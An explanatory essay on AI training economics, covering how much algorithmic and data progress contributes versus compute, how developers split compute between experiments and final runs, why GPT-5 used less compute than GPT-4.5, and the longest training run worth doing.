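A 2026 article, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers took a published model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, reduced it 3.7-fold. The yearly gains were 1.51-fold for data, 1.24-fold for model design and 1.57-fold for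 both together. Over six years the combined gain comes to about 15-fold, so multiplying the separate gains, which gives 44-fold, exaggerates the total, as with the Transformer refinements.

This is better evidence for the importance of data than a comparison of two finished models, but the result may not hold at larger scales. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they can't absorb much. Large models can learn from lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that they have to train on it repeatedly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Some changes in model design, by contrast, do little for a small model but prevent training failures in a large one, so a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows almost none of their benefit.

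The experiment also left out synthetic data, material written by experts and all of post-training, which may have become more important recently. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

### A sceptical breakdown and the replies

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argued that estimates of three- or four-fold gains a year are far too high if they refer to the core learning algorithm. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes put the total gain since 2018 at less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. This allows roughly 3-fold for mixture-of-experts, 1.5-fold for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested and 2-fold for everything they left out. Byrnes counted longer context windows, better data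 and new kinds of post-training separately, but did not doubt their importance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has guessed that algorithms and related improvements now yield a fourfold gain each year. Byrnes explained this guess differently, suggesting that some of the gain may be counted twice. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But anyone who measures the growth in compute by the number of chips has already counted that gain.

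As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. Byrnes guessed these figures to show that the account is consistent. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or nearly twofold a year. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar total. They estimate that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but they attribute all of this to algorithmic progress, which makes the rate about 2.5-fold a year.

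Several readers disagreed with parts of the breakdown. One listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer called Muon that alone may be worth a factor of two. A co-author replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, which excludes many of these methods. The paper is therefore weak evidence that progress has been slow since then.

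The same critic pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023 to get the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The critic took this to show how much a developer's unpublished methods help. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about twenty times as much text from books, so data could explain the difference just as well. Either way, a tenfold gap in efficiency between developers is the kind of variation Whitfill warned about.

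Larger runs could have misled the statistical studies, because compute and time rise together so closely that the fit separates their effects poorly. Separating them is possible in principle, since the data after 2018 include many models of different sizes from the same years. Ho and colleagues said their 2025 study had too few starting models, across too narrow a range of compute, to test for scale dependence.

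Much of the disagreement arises because estimates count different things. An estimate of 30% a year for the core algorithm is compatible with a several-fold yearly gain from all improvements combined. The higher figures depend on data and post-training, which researchers have measured least.

### What small experiments miss

Scale-dependent improvements make it harder to use small experiments to choose methods for a large run. Suppose a new method is exactly as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its advantage grows by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in compute, as in the LSTM comparison. In a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP, it would be about half as efficient as the old method, and a developer would probably reject it. In a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would be about 34 times as efficient. Small tests can also overstate a method's benefit at scale, as they may for data filtering.

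A developer can reduce the risk by testing at several sizes and comparing slopes. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's growing advantage this way, with very little compute. But this approach requires good settings for both methods at every size, and it works less well when the advantage appears only at larger scales. For example, the recommendations from Kaplan and Chinchilla give almost the same efficiency at about 10²⁰ FLOP, and finding Kaplan's mistake took a compute-intensive series of larger runs.

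Forethought adds that larger runs make good ideas easier to recognize. A new method usually starts out badly tuned and competes with an old one that researchers have refined for years. At small scale, poor tuning can hide the new method's modest advantage, but at large scale even a badly tuned Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. A large training run therefore also tests whether methods keep working at a size that nobody has tried before.

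In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson's team (2025) examined which past advances needed large amounts of compute to show their value. They reviewed the history of well-documented model families and tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, smaller than the original. Layer normalization (which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range), rotary encoding of word order and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute the Transformer's comparisons between tokens) all helped at this small scale. Together they gave a gain equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much compute.

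The Transformer needed large compute to show its full gain, which the team put at 10 to 50 times or more. The importance of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, also became clear only as models grew. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem. Josephson estimated that such scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

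That percentage depends largely on one invention, since nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and methods derived from it. The team also ran its own tests at only one model size and relied on other papers for the rest. The 3.5-fold figure is not directly comparable with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, because FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations.

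Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the software intelligence explosion, doubted that developers need very large runs to find scale-dependent gains. He argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can now afford a run at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a small experiment at a leading developer may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many of these gains. Running 200 H100s for a month at 40% utilization performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as the largest runs that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to. The compute for one run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cover about 140 such experiments.

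## Choosing between a bigger run and better algorithms

A developer that devotes more compute to experiments gets better methods but has less left for the training run that uses them. A small calculation illustrates where the balance might lie, though no developer has said that it plans this way.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a developer has a compute budget C for one model. It puts a share s into the final training run and the rest, (1 − s)C, into research. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency grows as research compute to the power k, so that doubling research compute multiplies efficiency by 2^k. Effective compute is then

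E = a × sC × ((1 − s)C)^k

where a is a constant. Neither a nor C affects the best division, so the developer only needs to maximize s × (1 − s)^k. The logarithm of this is ln s + k ln(1 − s), and setting its derivative to zero gives 1/s = k/(1 − s). The best share for the final run is therefore

s = 1/(1 + k)

| k | Gain in efficiency when research compute doubles | Best share for the final run | Effective compute at a 10% share, relative to the best |
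|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 67% | 25% |
| 1 | 2× | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | 4× | 33% | 55% |
| 3 | 8× | 25% | 69% |
| 9 | 512× | 10% | 100% |

A share near 10%, like the one Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, would be best only if k were about 9. At that value, doubling research compute would make training 512 times as efficient, far more than researchers have measured.

OpenAI's growth during 2025 gives a rough idea of a realistic k. Its stock of chips grew about 4.4-fold, while research fell from about 74% of its compute spending to about half, so its research compute grew roughly threefold. If algorithmic efficiency also grew threefold, k is about 1. If efficiency grew tenfold, k is about 2.1 and the best share is 32%. Both values of k are probably too high, because some of the efficiency gains came from hiring more researchers and learning from other developers.

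Missing the best share sets a developer back less than one might expect. With k at 1, a developer that puts only 10% of its compute into the final run loses about one and a half doublings of effective compute. That is a little under four months of progress at the frontier, by Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimates. Fairly modest considerations that the model leaves out could therefore justify a low share.

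### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the developer has no earlier research and that its research helps only one AI model. A developer with years of research behind it should choose a larger run, because new experiments add proportionally less to what it knows. If its past research equals half of the current budget, the best share for the training run becomes 1.5/(1 + k), or 75% when k is 1. But research also helps later models, which is a reason to do more of it.

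These two corrections cancel exactly if the budget grows by the same factor every year, the developer trains one model a year, and it values a given percentage gain equally in every model. The best share is then 1/(1 + k) again, whatever the growth rate. For example, if budgets triple every year, this year's research makes up two thirds of all the research behind this year's model, two ninths of the research behind next year's, and so on, and these fractions add up to one. A developer should make the run larger still if it cares most about its next model, or if it expects scale-dependent improvements, since a larger run benefits more from them.

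The low measured share must have other causes, and one is how compute is classified. Compute that generates synthetic data counts as research, although the data goes straight into a training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the harder question of whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. Counting either kind of compute as part of the final run would raise that run's share.

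The size of a developer's clusters matters more. The formula allows any share of a year's budget to go into one run, but a run can only use chips that are available together, and only for a limited time. A developer that runs half of its chips for three months uses only an eighth of its chip time for the year. To put 50% of its research compute into final runs, it would have to keep half of its research chips on them all year.

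A very large model is also expensive to serve. The cost of each token rises roughly in proportion to the model's active parameters, the ones it uses for that token. All of its parameters have to fit in the memory of the machines that serve it. A server with eight H100 chips has 0.64 terabytes of memory, enough for 640 billion parameters at one byte each. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that OpenAI designed GPT-5 for servers of this kind, and guesses that it has between 300 and 900 billion parameters. Serving costs therefore favor smaller models and smaller runs, although a developer can avoid some of the cost by distilling a large model into a small one.

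### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI has not explained the decision, but Epoch AI has described the likely reasons in detail.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less. If pre-training costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, tripling post-training adds $4 million, while tripling pre-training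 adds $400 million.

Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques could reduce the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training and match a model that would otherwise have cost $202 million. The saving varies by benchmark, and the estimate is based on limited data and leaves out the experiments needed to make the techniques work.

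This explains how OpenAI could build a better model with less training compute, but the company could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and perhaps done better still. Epoch AI thought this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires many attempts, and each one takes more time and compute when the model is large. Developers also need time to design suitable tasks and data, and many trials to find settings that work.

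OpenAI had little time to spare because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

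Serving costs may also have mattered. Epoch AI was unsure how much, because OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into one that was cheaper to serve. But OpenAI would have had to finish post-training the larger model first, which was unattractive because time was short. A quick release and lower serving costs were both reasons to choose a smaller run, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed.

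### The pause in larger runs

Other developers made similar choices. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. The largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used well over three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

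Chips were also scarce. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Josh You estimated that such a run needs at least 200,000 chips and probably more, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. At 40% utilization, finishing in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s. Josh You told Transformer that using around half of the company's chips this way "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments. Probably only xAI's Colossus site in Memphis could have held the whole run. Other developers would have had to connect several data centers, which is less efficient.

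Even without these problems, nobody could have kept up the old pace for long. Training a model 100 times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year. Josh You thought that one every three years might be feasible, but that still requires capacity to grow nearly fivefold each year.

xAI did choose a very large run. Its Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate, and GPT-5 soon roughly matched it with far less. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". Lohn could also see why a company might do so, since money is easier to come by than good algorithms. A newer developer with plenty of chips and fewer proven methods may do better with an inefficient large run than by waiting for its research to catch up.

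Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, described the more usual order on a podcast in 2025, saying that before the large run, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." The simple model leaves out this reason to experiment because it assumes that every run succeeds. A real run can fail or disappoint, and experiments reduce that risk. The larger the planned run, the more compute a developer can justify using to test its methods first.

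Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expected pre-training to grow again. He wrote that it was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", the point at which each further gain requires multiplying the compute. Epoch AI made a similar argument, using an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling post-training would then take about as much compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with far more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that shortages of pre-training data or of tasks for reinforcement learning might prevent this. Josh You did not expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

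### The return to scale with GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes it as the company's first model since GPT-4.5 with a completely retrained base, which implies that GPT-5 and its immediate successors did not have entirely new base models. If so, OpenAI spent more than a year mostly improving what it did after pre-training, which fits Epoch AI's account.

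GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said that training it was the company's largest run ever and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that pre-training alone used more than 100,000 (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, Yicai, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that they were Grace Blackwell chips and that OpenAI planned to bring another 400,000 online (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*).

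OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute, and its president, Greg Brockman, would not discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The number of chips still allows a rough estimate. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilization 100,000 of them complete about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5, about 185 million H100-hours, is nearly the same amount at the same utilization. GPT-6 would have passed GPT-4.5's training compute after about a month, or about two if the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. This estimate and OpenAI's statement that the run was its largest make it very likely that Epoch AI's prediction was correct.

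The run would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP after just under four months, earlier than You expected. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it lasted that long. *GPT 6*, an unofficial timeline of the model's development, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in March 2026 that the company was using the Texas site to train what he thought would be the best model in the world. The timeline identifies that model as GPT-6, but Altman may have meant GPT-5.5, which came out the following month.

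A larger run did not necessarily take a larger share of research compute. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 100,000 chips amount to about 15% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Running them for just under four months would use about 5% of that fleet's chip time for a year. If research had half of the chips, as it did in 2025, the run took about 9% of research compute, and less if the fleet grew during the year. This is close to the 2024 estimate. OpenAI seems to have returned to larger runs mainly because it had many more chips, without shifting compute away from experiments. Even so, Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had canceled its video product, Sora, because it needed to concentrate its limited compute on fewer things.

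The new model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The higher price is consistent with a larger model, although prices also depend on competition. Any model that makes full use of 10²⁷ FLOP has to be very large. The comment on *My picture of the present in AI* assumes about 120 training tokens per active parameter, which implies 1.2 trillion active parameters and perhaps 5 to 10 trillion in total.

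GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Not all of the four-point gain comes from the larger run, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". To separate the effect of the larger run from that of better methods, someone would have to train a smaller model with the same methods and publish the result.

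Room for bigger runs is growing quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A developer could then make its final run far larger and still do more experiments than before. At that point, data may limit training more than chips do. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a model trained at the largest scale in 2028 would need 4 times as much data as is available, and one trained in 2031 would need 15 times as much. Such a shortage would make better ways of using or generating data more valuable, which is a reason to keep devoting resources to research.

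### Developers with less compute

In the simple model, a larger compute budget allows both a larger training run and more research on algorithms, so effective compute grows as C^(1 + k). With k at 1, a developer with ten times as much compute as a rival would have 100 times as much effective compute, if neither learned from the other.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether Chinese companies and developers of open models can overcome a tenfold gap in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A common argument is that scarcity makes companies with less compute more inventive, because they have to use it efficiently and may be more willing to try risky methods. A leading developer with a huge training run has more to lose if an untested idea fails. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, came up with multi-head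 latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

The cost of a failed run is a weaker reason than it seems to expect more caution from a large developer. The failure costs it more money, but not necessarily a larger share of its budget. GPT-4.5 accounted for about 8% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, whereas MiniMax put an estimated 22.6% of its research compute into final runs. A richer developer can also test an unusual method first in a medium-sized run, which might be as large as a poorer developer's flagship run. However, a late release could lose it more customers, which may be a better reason to expect caution.

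Epoch AI doubted that developers with little compute find new methods faster. These developers can run fewer experiments, and improvements that depend on scale help them less. They also pay researchers less. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI produced many of the most important advances, including modern language models based on the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

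This record supports Epoch AI's view but doesn't show that compute was the cause. Google and OpenAI also employed many of the best researchers, and some of their ideas may have taken little compute to discover. Gundlach and colleagues could detect the Transformer's growing advantage with small experiments, but only after someone had invented it. More compute is probably most useful for deciding which of many plausible ideas to use in a large run, and less useful for coming up with them.

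Smaller developers can also copy what larger ones have built. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within about seven months, using limited public information and roughly half the compute. It scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times that.

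If all methods spread immediately, the 100-fold gap in the simple model would shrink only to the original tenfold difference in compute, because leading developers can also copy methods from smaller ones, especially from those that publish their models. A developer that copies a method also needs time to train a new model with it, perhaps three months, and the leaders keep improving during that time.

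Distillation helps smaller developers more than the leaders, because it lets them copy abilities that the leaders have already paid to develop. Epoch AI guessed that it could reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The savings are greatest for narrow skills. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the small model scored 83.9% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored only 33.8%, compared with R1's 71.5%. A version with 32 billion parameters scored much higher, at 94.3% and 62.1%, but it had nearly as many active parameters as R1.

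Suppose distillation reduced a smaller developer's disadvantage from tenfold to threefold. The developer would still need methods three times as efficient as the leaders' to match them. Its methods would have to be a year ahead if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or about six months ahead if it improves tenfold a year. The developer would also have to keep those methods secret, which is difficult for a company that publishes its models.

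## How long a training run should last

A developer can make a training run larger without buying more chips by running it for longer. But chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, and a rival that starts later can use the improvements from the beginning. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula, based on this trade-off, for the longest run worth doing. With recent estimates of progress, the formula gives a limit of eight or nine months, while the largest language models with known training times took about three months to train.

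A late starter also caught up in genetics. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and in 1998 still expected to need another five years. Craig Venter then started a company to do the same work in two years with newer methods, and the company and the project finished first drafts at about the same time.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a fixed date T and has a fixed amount of money for chips. It buys the chips at time S and trains on them until T. If H(S) is the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform when bought at time S, each dollar gives

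F = H(S) × (T − S)

operations by the deadline. Waiting makes H(S) larger and leaves less time to use the chips. If hardware improves exponentially at rate g, then H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS), and the derivative of F with respect to S is

H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1]

This is zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years. If a run would be longer, delaying its start by a day gains more compute from better chips than it loses from the shorter training time. If it would be shorter, starting a day earlier is better.

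The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years, which makes g about 0.28 and the best run length about 3.55 years. Over that time, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

### Better algorithms and larger budgets

Hardware is the slowest of the things that improve while a developer waits. If hardware improves at rate g_H, algorithmic efficiency grows at rate g_S, and the developer has to choose its methods before the run starts, the best length is 1/(g_H + g_S). Sevilla and colleagues estimated g_S from a 44-fold gain over seven years that Hernandez and Brown had measured in image recognition. That makes g_S about 0.54 per year and cuts the best length to 1.2 years.

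Spending on large training runs was growing even faster, by about 2.8-fold a year (a rate of 1.03), so a developer that waited could also expect a larger budget. Adding this rate in the same way gives the shortest limit in the table.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
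| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budget, adding chips during the run | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget, adding chips during the run | 10.2 months |

The article's opening summary still gives one of these limits as under three months. That figure predates a 2023 correction, which raised the result for all three rates together to 6.5 months.

### Adding chips during a run

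A developer with a growing budget doesn't have to wait for the money before it starts. It can begin with the chips it can afford now and add more as money comes in. If I(t) is the total budget available by time t, the run then performs

H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du

operations, with the integral running from S to T. The first term is the work done by the chips bought at the start. The integral adds the work done by each later purchase, where I′(u) is the rate at which new money arrives.

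Delaying the start increases the first purchase, because more money has come in. But without the delay, the developer could have spent that money on chips for the same run, so the delay reduces the integral by the same amount. The budget's growth rate cancels out of the derivative, and the best length is again 1/g_H, or about 3.6 years.

Better algorithms are harder to add halfway. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues published a case that Sebastian DeLorenzo had developed, in which the developer can add chips during the run but has to keep the algorithms it started with. The best length L then solves

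(1 + g_S/G) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I/G²) × (e^(GL) − 1) = 1

where g_I is the growth rate of the budget and G = g_H + g_I. With the 2022 rates, L is about 10.2 months. This is shorter than the 1.2 years for hardware and algorithms with a fixed budget, even though the developer no longer has to wait for money. When the budget is growing, chips bought later do much of the work. Starting later gives all of that work better algorithms, and costs the developer only what the first few chips would have done in the meantime.

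The equation leaves out the drawbacks of moving a half-trained model onto new chips. Developers choose a model's shape to suit the chips they plan to use, and new chips often have more memory, faster connections and different number formats. A model designed for the old chips may therefore leave part of the new ones idle.

Assuming that a run cannot use new algorithms once it has started makes the limit on its length too short, since developers do make changes during a run, as the K2 Team did with its data mix. Suppose hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, and the developer buys all its chips at the start. The limit is 8.6 months if the run cannot use any new methods, about 11 months if it can use half of the yearly algorithmic gain (on a logarithmic scale) as it arrives, and about 17 months if it can use all of it. Even in the last case the limit is not much longer,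 because work done near the end becomes so efficient that an early start adds little.

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, for 296 days and kept changing its design and settings along the way. It then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. After 20% as much training, the new version won 98% of its games against the original. Much of the original run's early compute had therefore gone into methods that OpenAI later replaced, although the company had needed the long run to find the better ones.

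### The 2025 update

The 2022 estimate for algorithms came from image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues considered it the most uncertain number in the model. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer estimates. It used a threefold yearly gain for algorithms, with an interval of 2 to 6, and a 1.35-fold gain for hardware, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. The longest run worth doing is then

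1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years

or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Epoch AI left out rising budgets because it thought developers could add new chips to a run with some engineering effort. The case from May 2026 suggests that budgets should still make some difference. If computing power for the largest runs grows 3.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI has separately estimated, the budget must be growing about 2.4-fold. With these rates, DeLorenzo's equation gives a limit of just under seven months.

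A developer loses surprisingly little by making a run much shorter than the limit. In the simple model, a run that lasts a fraction x of the limit achieves x × e^(1 − x) of the best possible effective compute. With a limit of 8.6 months, a three-month run gets about 67% as much effective compute as a full-length run that finishes on the same date, because the shorter run starts later with better chips and methods. The lost third is a little over half a doubling, which the frontier makes up in about six weeks, according to 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues.

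The three-month run also leaves the chips free for other work. The model doesn't account for this because it assigns the whole purchase price to one run, as if the chips were worthless afterwards. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) instead counts only the value the chips lose during the run, and assumes that better hardware reduces their value by about 28% a year. On that basis, a 90-day run uses up about 8% of the chips' value and an 8.6-month run about 23%. The longer run costs nearly three times as much and gives 1.5 times the effective compute.

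Renting strengthens the case for short runs. If a developer pays only for the chip-hours it uses, a fixed budget buys as many over a week as over a year. It should therefore wait until the last moment, when chips are cheaper and methods better, and rent as many chips as it can. Sevilla and colleagues recognized this but expected it to apply only to runs that need a small part of the available capacity. The largest runs need so many chips that nobody could rent enough to finish in a week.

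### How long runs have actually lasted

Epoch AI has collected training times for a large number of models. The figures for some of the largest language models up to early 2025 are:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
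| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

Training times rose about sixfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and then stayed close to three months. Several developers trained for longer, but with less compute. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days, using less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and LG trained its even smaller EXAONE 4.0 for 133 days. Developers with fewer chips may need more time to train a model of a given size.

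Epoch AI found that training times for notable models of every kind have grown 1.2-fold a year since 2010. Its 2025 update covered only language models that were among the five largest when they came out. For the 38 of these from after 2020 with known training times, training times grew about 1.4-fold a year, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If that continued, the largest runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

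On this trend, the largest runs would have taken about four months in early 2025 and about seven by the autumn of 2026. Grok 3 took only three months. There is little newer evidence because the leading developers rarely say how long they train. In November, the anonymous commenter gw wrote in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that outsiders usually put the largest runs at three to four months, and inferred that OpenAI had produced two new base models five or six months apart. Two runs can overlap, so either could have lasted longer than the gap. Still, the gap and the flat figures since GPT-4 make seven-month runs look unlikely. Much of the 1.4-fold trend probably comes from the early 2020s, when runs were short enough to lengthen easily.

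It is also becoming harder to say when a run ends. Developers can keep applying reinforcement learning to the same base model and release several versions along the way. Counting all that work as one run would make recent runs longer, even if pre-training still takes about three months.

### Whether developers choose run lengths this way

In 2023 a student working with a mentor at Epoch AI tested the model against past training runs. The starting dataset had 746 runs, but most lacked a training time, and only 95 had enough information for most of the tests. The longest run took 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded the tightest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months under the estimates of the time, but was consistent with the other versions.

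Other results fit the model badly. On average, runs used chips released 2.5 years earlier, with about half as much computing power per dollar as the best chip on sale. If developers were delaying their runs to get better hardware, they would mostly use new chips. The model also implies that, among runs from the same year, longer ones should have less efficient hardware, because their developers bought it earlier. The student found no such relationship in any year except 2016, which had only four runs.

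Limiting the test to longer or larger runs changed little. The chips were on average 2.5 years old in runs of more than 100 hours and three years old in runs of more than 10²⁰ FLOP. But 10²⁰ FLOP is very little compute by current standards, so the result may not apply to companies that order new chips by the hundred thousand.

The student also found that longer runs performed more operations per dollar, and took this as evidence that developers could have gained by training for longer. This evidence is weaker because the student counted the full price of the chips as a cost of each run, so almost any extra training time would raise the number of operations per dollar.

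Most developers wouldn't delay a run to get better hardware, because new chips come out every one to two years and most runs last weeks or a few months. Moving the start by a month usually leaves a developer with the same choice of chips. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the student that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict to plan around in this way. The student was more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that it would not in the future.

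Sevilla later replied that the limit could hold even if developers had other motives. As he understood it, they mostly compare the improvement they see during training with the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later. A developer in a hurry will stop sooner than one that cares only about compute per dollar, so the same limit applies to both. He still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace.

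The reply is sound as a defense of an upper limit, but the 2022 article made the stronger claim that in any quarter, the model with the most compute would come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. The training times don't support that. Falcon-180B trained for 180 days, much closer to the limit than GPT-4's 95 days, but GPT-4 used over five times as much compute because OpenAI had more chips.

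The motive that Sevilla described allows a rough calculation of how long a run should last. On a fixed set of chips, compute grows in proportion to the training time t, so capability grows as k × ln(t). Its yearly rate of improvement is k/t, which falls as the run goes on. By the 2025 estimates of Ho and colleagues, k is about 0.168 and the best models gain 0.55 units a year. The developer starts to fall behind rival models when k/t drops below 0.55, which happens after 0.31 years, or 3.7 months.

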